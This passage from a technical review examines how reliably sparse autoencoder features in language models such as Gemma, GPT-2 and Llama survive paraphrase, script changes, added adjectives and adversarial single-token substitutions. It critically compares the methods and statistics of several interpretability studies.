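Their most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features that reads layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It is part of Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 met the conditions for testing, and most of those scored well on sensitivity. But even among the 1,347 features with good labels (0.9 or more in automated scoring), 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Across all the tested features, the correlation between label score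 and sensitivity was only 0.24.

A score based on only ten texts per feature is coarse. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance can't explain the 23, because a feature with that sensitivity would score 0.2 or less in fewer than one in 10,000 tests.

Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million, so the failure rate roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active. Among SAEs of the same width, those with more features active at once scored higher, which conflicts with Huang and colleagues' finding on the number of active features.

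These results depend on the new texts resembling the old ones. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human raters several activating excerpts for a feature and one other text, without revealing where that text came from. The raters judged 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with a good label. They called 79% of these "indistinguishable" from the excerpts and only one "unrelated". For comparison, they called 83% of genuine activating texts "indistinguishable". They rated every text written for a different feature as unrelated or weakly related, so they weren't approving everything.

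The check was small, and at least one rater was an author of the paper. It included only 24 genuine texts, so the true figure for them could be anywhere between about 64% and 93%, and the check could have missed a moderate difference in quality between generated and genuine texts. Still, bad writing is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because raters found nearly four in five of the failing texts indistinguishable from real ones.

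### What a high sensitivity score leaves out

Most features in the widest SAEs were not scored. To be scored, a feature had to activate on at least 15 texts in two million tokens, which ruled out rare features. It also had to stay active on at least 90% of its excerpts after they were shortened. The shortening condition alone removed 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million.

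This condition excludes features that need more than ten tokens of preceding context, which would fail on any short text however stable they were otherwise. But it may also remove features that are simply fragile. In an appendix table covering 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.830 before filtering and 0.983 after it. For the Gemma 2 2B SAEs in that table, average sensitivity before filtering fell from 0.918 at a width of 4,000 to about 0.83 at 65,000, but after filtering it was about 0.98 at both widths. These figures suggest that nearly all of the decline with width in the smaller SAEs came from features that the filter removes.

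Some low scores may also be artefacts of the generated texts. In about 30% of these texts, the word meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it, and failures were more common in these cases. Tian and colleagues suspect that three of the eight features with good labels and a sensitivity of zero failed because the generated texts began with that word.

A bigger limitation is that a high score can't show whether a feature responds to a word or to an idea. The prompt asks GPT-4.1-mini to preserve whatever the excerpts have in common, including their vocabulary. In one example from the paper, a feature is active on the word "resource" in passages about programming, and the new texts all contain "resource" too. A feature that responds only to that word would score 1.0, and so would a feature for the underlying idea. The test is therefore easier than a paraphrase in that the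 shared word can stay, though it is harder in other ways. This makes it risky to compare the Gemma Scope averages with the 0.585 that Huang and colleagues found for rare features under full paraphrase, and the SAEs also differ.

### Changing the script, the wording and the language

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian to separate the effects of script, wording and language, because Serbian has two scripts that a fixed rule converts into each other. The study starts from 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, each with a paraphrase. Native speakers reviewed the paraphrases and corrected 4% in English, 9% in Russian and 29% in Serbian.

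Karne ran all the versions through Gemma 3 27B and used JumpReLU SAEs with 16,000 features to compare which features were active at the last token. The right-hand column below converts the average Jaccard similarity into the share of active features that two versions have in common, assuming that both have the same number of active features.

| What differs between the two texts | Jaccard similarity | Shared features |
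|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, wording and language | 0.39 | 56% |
| Everything, including the meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

More than half of the features stayed active when script, wording and language all changed together. Rescaled so that the 23% floor counts as zero, the overlap is 0.43, so a good part of the active set follows the meaning. However, changing only the script replaced about 16% of the features. Some of those may be legitimate features for Cyrillic or Latin letters. The same sentence also splits into more tokens in Cyrillic, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap across sentences.

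*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study of 30 sentences, also found that script matters less than wording. Averaged over five Gemma 3 models, the Jaccard similarity was 0.58 between versions of a sentence in the two scripts, about 0.54 between a sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.28 between unrelated sentences. Larger models separated meaning from script better. From the smallest model to the largest, similarity between scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while similarity between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

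### Whether the labels hold across languages

In the larger study, Karne also tested individual labels from Neuronpedia, because a large overlap between active sets doesn't show that any particular label is right. The test used features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model removed features whose labels described spelling, a script or a language, leaving those whose labels described content. The table gives the share of cases in which these features were inactive on another version of the same sentence.

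| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On unrelated sentences, the same features were inactive 77% to 96% of the time, so they were at least fairly selective.

The English figures probably overstate how stable SAE features are in general. Every feature in the pool had already stayed active through a translation and a rewording, and a feature picked at random would likely fail to fire on more paraphrases. The selection also exaggerates the gap between Serbian and the other two languages, because a feature had to be active in English and Russian to enter the pool but did not have to be active in Serbian.

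The gap between the two Serbian scripts is harder to explain by how the features were selected. They were selected on Russian text, which is in Cyrillic, so the selection should, if anything, have favoured the Cyrillic version. But by layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script. Gemma 3 12B showed nearly the same ratio in its deepest tested layer, and the 1B model showed a smaller one. Karne suggests that the cause is training data, since Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of pages in a large web crawl and most Serbian web text is in Latin script. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The miss rates also don't show whether the misses come from the SAE or whether the language model itself handles Serbian less well in Cyrillic.

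Karne then examined 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the texts that activated the feature most strongly, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The feature was unstable, because it stopped firing when only the script changed. But the label was a poor description of what the feature had responded to in the sentence, so the miss is weak evidence that the feature overlooks emergency preparedness.

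Correcting the miss rates for this requires ratings of both the misses and the cases where the feature stayed active. Karne, the sole rater, checked only the misses, so multiplying the miss rates by 0.58 would be a mistake. If the labelled concept was also absent from 42% of the cases where the feature stayed active, the miss rate on sentences that contain the concept would be the same as the published one.

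### Features that respond to the wording without the concept

A feature can also be active when its concept is missing. Tests on similar text tend not to catch this, because a concept and its usual wording mostly occur together. Take a feature labelled "step-by-step reasoning":

| | With planning phrases | Without planning phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "First, I need to divide the four bananas between two friends, so each gets two" | "Four bananas between two friends makes two each" |
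| No reasoning | "First, I need to thank everyone for coming tonight" | "Thank you all for coming tonight" |

A reasoning feature should be active on both texts in the top row, while a feature for planning phrases would be active on both texts in the left column. If all 15 of a feature's excerpts came from the top left, GPT-4.1-mini would write ten more texts like them, so either kind of feature would get a high sensitivity score.

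Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the other combinations. They used a common method for finding reasoning features, which compares activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text, and took the 100 features with the largest difference for each combination of model, layer and dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, the list from a set of hard maths problems and the list from a set of general questions had only 11 to 32 features in common, which already gave some reason to doubt the lists.

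They then took the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary web text. In their main experiments, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations. A rise of 0.2 is small. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a passage with the added words would activate the feature more strongly than one without them in about 56 of 100 random pairs, where chance gives 50. Activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, in 23% to 66% of features. In two older Gemma 2 models the share was only 1% to 8%, so dependence on individual words varies a lot between models and their SAEs.

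The inserted words did not always reproduce the full response to reasoning text. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, they raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text, but the median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 for reasoning text.

Ma and colleagues then took 248 of the remaining features, which did not respond to inserted words, and used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each one detected and write two kinds of text to separate that pattern from reasoning. The first kind contained the pattern but, in the researchers' view, no reasoning. It counted as a success if the feature's activation exceeded half of its highest value on the reasoning samples. The second kind paraphrased real reasoning without the pattern, and counted as a success if the activation stayed below 5% of that highest value. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at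 each kind of text per round.

It judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. One was active on bookshelf assembly instructions written in the style of "I first need to determine", but almost inactive on a plainly worded solution to a problem about dividing candies. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a text about packing china.

Gemini searched for these texts with information about which pattern to avoid, so its successes don't give a failure rate. But the search was rarely difficult, taking at most two rounds for three quarters of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number.

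Some of the test texts are also open to dispute. The bookshelf text includes advice to look for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom, which is arguably reasoning. One paraphrase mentions shortcuts for multiplying large numbers but doesn't carry out a calculation, so it may have lost the reasoning along with the wording. Since Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final judgment, a useful control would be to run the same search on features for simpler concepts. If none of those features passed either, the result would reflect the test's difficulty more than anything particular to reasoning.

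Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour a verbal cue. They write the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The term g stands for everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and the next, spread evenly and at random over k − 1 other directions, and b is its overall strength. Suppose the SAE has a feature for each direction and pays a penalty λ for each unit of activation. It then keeps a − λ/2 of the cue, provided a is larger than λ/2. The squared strength that it keeps of the varying part is on average at most

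b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the SAE keeps 56% of the cue's squared strength, regardless of the number of other directions. It keeps at most 48% of the varying part when that part covers 16 directions, 5% at 64 directions and 0.3% at 144. Keeping a small component increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so the SAE sets nearly all of them to zero.

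This assumes that different pieces of reasoning share nothing except the cue. If they also shared a direction specific to reasoning, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their tests, and they leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, none of which would pass as a reasoning feature when tested alone.

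## Finding out why a feature drops out

When a feature switches off under a harmless change, the language model may be representing the text differently, or the cause may be in the SAE. In the SAE, the feature's score may have fallen, other features may now score higher, or a more specific feature may have replaced it. A tester can tell these causes apart by checking for them in that order.

### The order of the checks

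The tester can check the model by measuring the relative shift of h and running a probe for the feature's concept, as described earlier. If the probe still detects the concept, the tester then compares the feature's score with its cutoff.

Let s be the feature's score, c the cutoff it has to exceed, and m = s − c its active margin. On the changed text these become s′, c′ and m′. Huang and colleagues treat a loss as a change in the margin, so that an active feature drops out when m′ falls below zero. That change has two parts:

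m′ − m = (s′ − s) − (c′ − c)

The term s′ − s is the change in the feature's own score, and c′ − c is the change in its cutoff. In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature's threshold is the same for every input, so the feature drops out only because its score falls. In a TopK SAE, c is the kth highest score among all the other features, or zero if that score is negative.

The invented cases below all end with the feature switched off:

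| What happened | Score | Cutoff | Does the new score beat the old cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's score fell | 1.20 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 1.00 | No |
| Competitors rose | 1.20 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 1.30 | Yes |
| Both | 1.20 → 1.05 | 1.00 → 1.10 | Yes |
| The score fell below zero | 0.10 → −0.05 | 0 → 0 | No |

If the new score is above the old cutoff, the feature would have stayed active had the other features' scores not risen. When both the score and the cutoff changed, the tester should also compare the old score with the new cutoff. Here the old score of 1.20 is also above the new cutoff of 1.10, so neither change alone would have made the feature drop out.

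A feature's score can also fall while the probe still detects the concept in h. A more specific feature may now carry the information, so the tester should look for a newly active feature whose decoder direction is similar to the lost feature's.

### The effect of a larger active budget

Huang and colleagues studied what happens when a TopK SAE can select more features (a higher k). Larger SAEs usually have both a wider dictionary and a higher k, so comparing small and large SAEs can't separate the effects of the two. They therefore trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths and three values of k, using three random seeds for each combination. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations) under full paraphrase.

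| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the stability of rare features by 14.8 percentage points, while changing the width shifted it by about two. Reconstruction improved as k rose, with error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width, so a team that chose its SAE by reconstruction error would have picked the one with the least stable rare features.

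They attribute this to crowding at the cutoff. A higher k moves the cutoff further down the ranking, where scores are closer together and a small shift can reorder them. They call a text "near-cutoff" if the last selected score exceeds the first rejected one by less than 0.01. The share of such texts rose from 10% to 27% to 54% as k grew, but barely changed with width.

Another possible explanation is that a higher k changes which activations count. Suppose a feature ranks in the top 32 on ten texts and stays active after a paraphrase on seven of them, giving a sensitivity of 0.70. With k = 128, it is also active on ten more texts, where it ranks between 33 and 128. If it stays active on eight of the original ten but only two of the additional ten, its sensitivity falls to 0.50, even though it has become more reliable on the texts where it is strong.

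Which features count as rare also depends on k. In an SAE with 12,288 features, the average feature can be active on at most 0.26% of activations when k is 32, and on 1.04% when k is 128. Some features that are rare at the lower k, because they fall below the 0.5% limit, will therefore not be rare at the higher k. The experiment shows convincingly that k matters more than width in these SAEs, but it does not show that a given activation becomes less stable as k grows.

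### How well the margin predicts a loss

If features drop out because they sit close to the cutoff, the active margin on the original text should predict which ones will go. Huang and colleagues sorted features into eight equal groups by margin, in an SAE with 12,288 features and k = 128. Four of the groups are shown here:

| Active margin | Share lost | Mean rank before | Mean rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
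| Up to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.561 to 0.875 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 4.47 to 62.3 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

They also report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.728 for layer 8. This means that if someone picks one lost and one surviving feature at random, the lost one has the smaller margin about 73% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. The other six layers they tested had higher AUROCs, from 0.747 to 0.850.

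The loss rates for all eight groups in the table give an AUROC of about 0.90, higher than 0.728, so the two figures probably describe different sets of cases. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs. They therefore seem to include every feature in the top 128, even those with negative scores, which the ReLU had already set to zero. These features can still count as lost even though they were never active.

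The ranks also suggest that many of the lost features stayed in the top 128 but had a score of zero or less. Features in the second row had an average rank of 99 after the paraphrase, yet 67.7% of them were lost. If all the lost features had fallen to rank 129 or worse, the survivors' average rank would have had to improve from about 72 to 37 or better, which is less likely. The 94.1% figure is therefore not the share of active features that competitors displaced, and 0.728 is the safer measure of how well the margin works.

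One of the published examples has the same problem. The source text is "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language", and the paraphrase calls BIGBANG a musical group that surpasses language barriers. A rare feature ranked 128th on the source, the last place available, and scored only 0.022 above the first rejected feature. That margin was unusually thin, since the median among the 49 losses Huang and colleagues collected was 0.285. On the paraphrase the feature ranked 155th, so a net 27 more features now scored higher. The crowding explanation predicts this kind of reordering. But Huang and colleagues warn that the source scores in these examples are often zero or negative, so this feature may not have been active to begin with. They also give it no label, so a reader can't judge whether the paraphrase kept whatever it responds to.

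Their check on a JumpReLU SAE avoids these difficulties because an active feature in this type of SAE has a positive score by definition. They followed 9,174 active features across 148 text pairs, using a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B. About 24% of the features dropped out, including 61.8% of those nearest their thresholds and 1.5% of those farthest away.

The details show how a margin protects a feature. In the four groups nearest the threshold, the average score fell by a similar amount, between 0.38 and 0.45, while the loss rate went from 62% down to 11%. The paraphrases moved these features about equally, and the ones with more room survived. Huang and colleagues give a formula for this, assuming that changes in the margin follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ:

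P(loss) = Φ((−m − μ)/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Using each group's average margin and average change, with σ set to 1 because that fits the data, the formula predicts loss rates of 63%, 51%, 29% and 5%. The actual rates were 62%, 48%, 29% and 11%. The formula works well near the threshold but underestimates losses further from it, where scores vary more.

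Part of the average fall in activation is a selection effect. Huang and colleagues chose features that were active on the source text, so some were unusually active there and would tend to be less active on any other text.

JumpReLU features have fixed thresholds, so other features cannot displace them, but the margin still predicts their loss well. Any cutoff would produce a link between small margins and dropout, so this link is not evidence that competition caused the losses in the TopK SAEs.

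### Why crowding is not a full explanation

A feature can lose its place to another only when more than k features have positive scores. But at high k, the kth highest score in Huang and colleagues' SAEs is often negative. When it is, every feature with a positive score gets a place, so a feature can only drop out because its own score fell to zero or below. This should happen most often at k = 128, where rare features were least stable. Because the kth score can be negative, some of the "near-cutoff" texts have a narrow gap between two features that are both off. Huang and colleagues define the two kinds of loss separately, but their tables don't show how many losses were of each kind.

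Their other results don't consistently link crowding to instability either:

| SAE | Near-cutoff texts | Rare-feature sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, k = 128, 200,000 training tokens | 66.5% | 0.793 |
| GPT-2, k = 128, 1 million training tokens | 61.8% | 0.748 |
| GPT-2, k = 128, 10 million training tokens | 54.0% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, k = 128 | 74.4% | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 64 | 18.6% | 0.647 |

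As the GPT-2 SAE trained longer, its cutoff became less crowded and its rare features became less stable, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Qwen had the most crowded cutoff and by far the highest sensitivity. Huang and colleagues advise against comparing the near-cutoff share across models, because each SAE has its own scale of scores and a gap of 0.01 may be small in one and large in another. The warning is fair, but it also means that the share can't explain why sensitivity differs so much between models. When Huang and colleagues used a training penalty to halve the crowding in GPT-2, rare-feature sensitivity fell, although the penalty also badly damaged reconstruction.

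The GPT-2 figures come from only 148 validation pairs, drawn from about 75 source texts. These pairs contain 918 cases of an active rare feature, or about six per pair. The paper also reports that 131 rare features are active on each source text. That is more than the 128 places available for active features, so 131 may be the number of different rare features in the whole sample. If so, the results cover about 5% of the SAE's 2,599 rare features. For SAEs with the same width, k, training budget and reconstruction error, the main table reports a sensitivity of 0.585, while an appendix table reports 0.454. This unexplained difference is nearly as large as the effect of k.

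How the features were read may matter more than any of this. Huang and colleagues ran the SAE on an average of h over as many as 64 tokens. This method is biased against features that respond to a single word, which may account for many of the negative scores. Their SAEs were also trained only briefly, for at most 20,000 steps of 256 activations each, or about five million activations in total. Rare-feature sensitivity was still falling as the training budget grew, so it could be different in a fully trained SAE.

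### Losses from an added adjective

In their adjective test, Bolik and colleagues looked at features on single nouns instead of averaging them over texts. Adding an adjective typically switched off 20% to 60% of a noun's features. Unlike a paraphrase, an added adjective adds new information, so the test measures only whether the old features remain.

When all k places in a TopK SAE hold positive scores, each new feature must replace an old one. If k is 32 and "yellow" brings in five new features, five old ones drop out, a loss rate of 16% even when the SAE is working as intended. The Gemma 3 SAEs that provide most of the evidence use JumpReLU, which can add features without dropping others, so a fixed limit does not explain their losses.

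The first adjective usually caused the largest loss of features, though later ones caused some loss too. This fits the idea that some of the lost features respond to a noun directly after "a", since only the first adjective breaks that sequence.

To find out whether the lost features had ever been present, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred and ran it on the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. So the model had often represented the feature and then stopped, at least in a form the SAE could detect. This evidence is tentative because an SAE trained on one layer may be inaccurate on the activations of another.

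They then looked at the scores of these previously active features on the noun. About 80% were near zero, and few were clearly negative. Bolik and colleagues conclude that most of the features had faded, rather than that something in the activation was pushing strongly against them. But they count any score between −θ and θ as "near zero", where θ is the feature's own JumpReLU threshold. A feature with θ = 1 is therefore near zero at 0.02, where it is almost absent, and at 0.98, just below its threshold. The 80% mixes features that vanished with features that nearly stayed on, and the active margins on the noun alone would help to separate them.

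Results differed in other models. In Mistral 7B, almost all of the previously active features had clearly negative scores. That SAE uses plain ReLU, so a feature with any positive score would still be active. Bolik and colleagues counted only scores between −0.1 and 0.1 as near zero.

In GPT-2, which had TopK SAEs, most of the lost features had scores that were neither near zero nor negative. At least for single-token nouns, those features must have scored above 0.1 and still missed the top k. Bolik and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it is more direct evidence of competition than the margins in Huang and colleagues' study, because these features still had positive scores when they switched off.

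None of this measures how far h itself moved. The adjective comes before the noun, so the model can mix the adjective's meaning into the noun's activation. If h shifted a lot, many of the feature losses would correctly reflect that change. A probe for "shovel" on both activations would show whether the model had kept the noun's meaning.

### When a more specific feature takes over

Training encourages absorption, which can make a feature drop out, as in the earlier example of the "maths" and "algebra" features. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the SAE can be sparser by activating only one.

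Suppose a is the direction for "starts with S" and b is the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "sun" is a, and for "short" it is a + b. Rebuilding a + b from two separate features takes a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. One feature with the direction (a + b)/√2 rebuilds it equally well with an activation of √2, about 1.41, which reduces the sparsity penalty. The encoder for the S feature can then use the direction a − b, which gives a score of 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". The S feature is therefore off on "short", even though the word starts with S and h contains a at full strength. A TopK SAE may have no such penalty, but using one feature instead of two frees a place for another.

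In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy SAE. They arranged the data so that a specific true feature occurred only when a more general one did. The SAE's general feature then switched off whenever the specific one was present, and the specific feature's direction came to include the general feature's direction. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this set-up.

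A harmless rewording can switch off a general feature that excludes a specific case. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with one feature for India and another for Asia except India. If a paraphrase changes "New Delhi signed the treaty" to "India signed the treaty", the Asia feature could switch off even though the text is still about an Asian country.

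*SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) measures absorption using a probe that predicts a word's first letter from h. A word counts as a case of absorption if the main feature for its first letter is off, the probe still predicts the letter correctly, and another active feature points in nearly the same direction as the probe and contributes to its result. For example, if the main feature for S is off on three of ten S words and all three meet these conditions, the absorption rate is 30%. A tester can apply the same method to a feature that turns off under paraphrase, using a probe for that feature's concept instead of one for the first letter.

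Absorption should also turn a feature off more consistently than a thin margin does. The Asia feature would be off in nearly every sentence where "India" is the only reference to Asia, while a feature with a thin margin should turn on and off as the rest of the sentence changes. Testing several paraphrases that all contain the suspect word can therefore help distinguish the two.

Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the feature losses they found. The Gemma 3 SAEs were trained with a Matryoshka objective, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct h on its own. This encourages the SAE to keep general features and is known to reduce absorption. If absorption were the main cause, these SAEs should lose noticeably fewer features than the others, but the pattern was broadly the same.

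This argument is reasonable but indirect. The SAEs without the Matryoshka objective were for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, so the language model changed along with the training method. Some other difference between the models could hide a smaller amount of absorption in Gemma. A fairer test would compare two SAEs on the same Gemma layer, one with the objective and one without. Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity also falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs gives the argument some support. It suggests that reducing absorption does not remove the problem, though it doesn't show how much absorption remained.

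### Interference between features

An adjective could also turn off some of the noun's features through the interference described earlier. Adding "yellow" to h slightly changes the scores of features unrelated to colour, and some may fall below their cutoffs.

Bolik and colleagues tested whether interference explains the losses by adding random mixtures of up to 2,000 feature directions to the noun's activation. They made each mixture as long as the original activation and repeated the test 50 times per noun. In some layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive amounts removed about as many features as real adjectives did. But these losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives tended to increase with depth. Mixtures that included negative amounts had little effect on Gemma and a large effect on GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, even though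 real adjectives caused similar losses in all of these models. They conclude that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause.

The mismatch is good evidence against general, random interference. It is weaker evidence against interference from a particular adjective, because the directions for "yellow" and "shovel" are not a random sample and one adjective probably moves h by much less than h's length. A closer test would add only the features that "yellow" activates, at their usual strength, and compare the feature losses with those from the real phrase. If the noun's features stayed active in this test, the model must have changed the noun's representation in some other way in the real phrase.

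### Whether more active features help or hurt

Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as the number of active features increased, but Tian and colleagues found that it rose in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 20 to 200 active features. At a width of 65,000, it rose by about two points at most, compared with the drop of nearly 15 points in GPT-2.

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
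|---|---|---|
| SAEs | JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, plus seven smaller types | TopK on GPT-2 small |
| Features included | Active on at least 15 texts in two million tokens, and on 90% of their own shortened excerpts | Active on 0.5% to 5% of activations |
| Original texts | Mostly those with the strongest activation | Any text on which the feature is active |
| New texts | Similar texts, which may reuse the key word | Full paraphrases |
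| Where they read the features | Individual tokens | An average over up to 64 tokens |

The type of SAE is unlikely to be the whole reason. Tian and colleagues saw the same general trend in their smaller SAEs, which included TopK SAEs, although those results were noisy. Feature frequency isn't the whole reason either, because the trend remained after they adjusted for it.

The word "rare" is also misleading in this comparison. In the Gemma Scope SAE with a million features and about 107 active at a time, the average feature is active on roughly 0.01% of tokens. Huang and colleagues' "rare" features are active at least 50 times as often, so the disagreement is not between common features in one study and truly rare ones in the other.

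The strength of the original activation is a more promising explanation. A higher k admits weaker activations, and Huang and colleagues count all of them. Tian and colleagues mostly start from a feature's strongest texts, where activations are well above the cutoff, and a looser limit on the number of active features makes it easier for the new texts to pass. Their condition on shortened excerpts also removes many features that are easily lost. A looser limit should reduce absorption as well, because there is less benefit to combining two features into one. More active features could therefore make strong activations more reliable while adding many unreliable weak ones, in which case both studies would be right about what they measured.

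Without any new training, a researcher could take a single TopK SAE with k = 128 and apply cutoffs of 32, 64 and 128 to its encoder scores on the same texts and paraphrases. Since the features would be identical each time, any change in sensitivity would come from the selection rule.

To settle this, researchers would need to train TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of one model, with matching numbers of active features, and run both kinds of test on the same features. They would measure activations both at single tokens and averaged over each text. Most importantly, they would report sensitivity separately for activations ranked in the top 32 on the original text and those ranked 33 to 128. If the top-32 activations are as stable at k = 128 as at k = 32, the decline in GPT-2 comes from counting weaker activations. If they are less stable, allowing more active features does make features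 less reliable, and Tian and colleagues probably missed this effect because they chose strongly activating texts and stable features.

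## Comparing harmless changes with the worst case

The losses in the previous section came from changes that nobody had selected for their effect on the features. Li and colleagues tested such changes alongside adversarial ones on the same SAEs, and presented their study at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) had reported an earlier round of the experiments, with two models and two datasets, and includes some breakdowns that help explain the later results.

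### The two tests and their results

The experiments cover Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and, in the later round, Gemma 2 2B. In the first round, both SAEs had about 131,000 features. The Llama SAE used TopK and was applied to layer 20, and the Gemma SAE used JumpReLU and was applied to layer 30.

The later round uses four datasets: AdvBench (harmful requests), AG News (news titles), SST2 (positive or negative sentences from film reviews) and Art & Science (sentences the researchers generated with ChatGPT). A typical Art & Science sentence has 20 to 25 tokens, so changing one token alters 4% to 5% of the text.

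Li and colleagues compared harmless and adversarial changes of at most one token. For the harmless test, they made 50 synonym variants of each input and averaged the results. For the adversarial test, they searched for the most disruptive replacement token at each position, then averaged over positions.

| Measure | Synonym | Most disruptive token |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original's strongest features | 66% to 73% | roughly 20% to 30% |
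| Selected single features that switched off | 0% | about 90% |

The adversarial overlap is an average over positions, so an adversary who could also choose the position could lower it by picking the most damaging one. Li and colleagues also expect that more computing power would produce stronger results.

In the first round, pairs of texts on different subjects had an average overlap of 31% in Art & Science and 33% in AG News. If the scores are rescaled so that 32% overlap counts as zero, the synonym results are between 0.50 and 0.60 and the adversarial results are slightly below zero. These figures are approximate because the 32% comes from the earlier round. But they mean that changing one adversarially chosen token can leave a sentence sharing no more features with its original than a text on a different subject does.

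The first round also shows how the result varies with depth. Here Li and colleagues added the most disruptive token they could find to the end of each Art & Science sentence, instead of replacing a token.

| SAE | Overlap between unrelated texts | Overlap with the original after the added token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 10 | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 32.4% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 21.4% | 6.8% |
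| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | 47.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 36.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 30.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 15.7% | 6.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that features are easier to disrupt in deeper layers, but unrelated texts also share fewer features there. In every row, the overlap after the added token is 32% to 48% of the overlap between unrelated texts, with no consistent trend in Gemma until the last layer. Much of the apparent increase in fragility could therefore come from the declining overlap between unrelated texts.

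### Why synonyms changed the set but none of the selected features

Synonym substitutions changed about 30% of the strongest features but switched off none of the features tested individually. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues tested for switching off only in the ten features that were most active on the original text.

Suppose a text has 100 active features, and replacing a word with a synonym turns off 30 of them but none of the ten strongest. The other 90 then have a loss rate of one in three. We would expect this difference from the active margins, since features far above their cutoff rarely drop out. The 0% loss rate in this example therefore applies only to the tenth of the features least likely to drop out, and is a poor estimate for a typical active feature.

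The overlap ratio may also exaggerate how many features switched off. In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature can stay active while falling from 95th to 105th place, but an overlap ratio with k = 100 counts it as lost.

Li and colleagues tested whether they could activate the features with the lowest values on the original text. Synonyms activated none of them, and neither did the adversarial search in the first round. Li and colleagues think many of these features are dead, meaning that no text activates them. Others may have started too far below their cutoffs. Either way, when the adversarial search also fails, the test does not help distinguish harmless changes from adversarial ones.

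The adversarial figure of about 90% raises a different problem. In the first round, Li and colleagues chose features in two ways. One was the selection just described, which uses only the original text. The other compares the original with a second, unrelated text and picks features that are active on one and inactive on the other. The success rates for replacing one token, across both models and both datasets, were very different:

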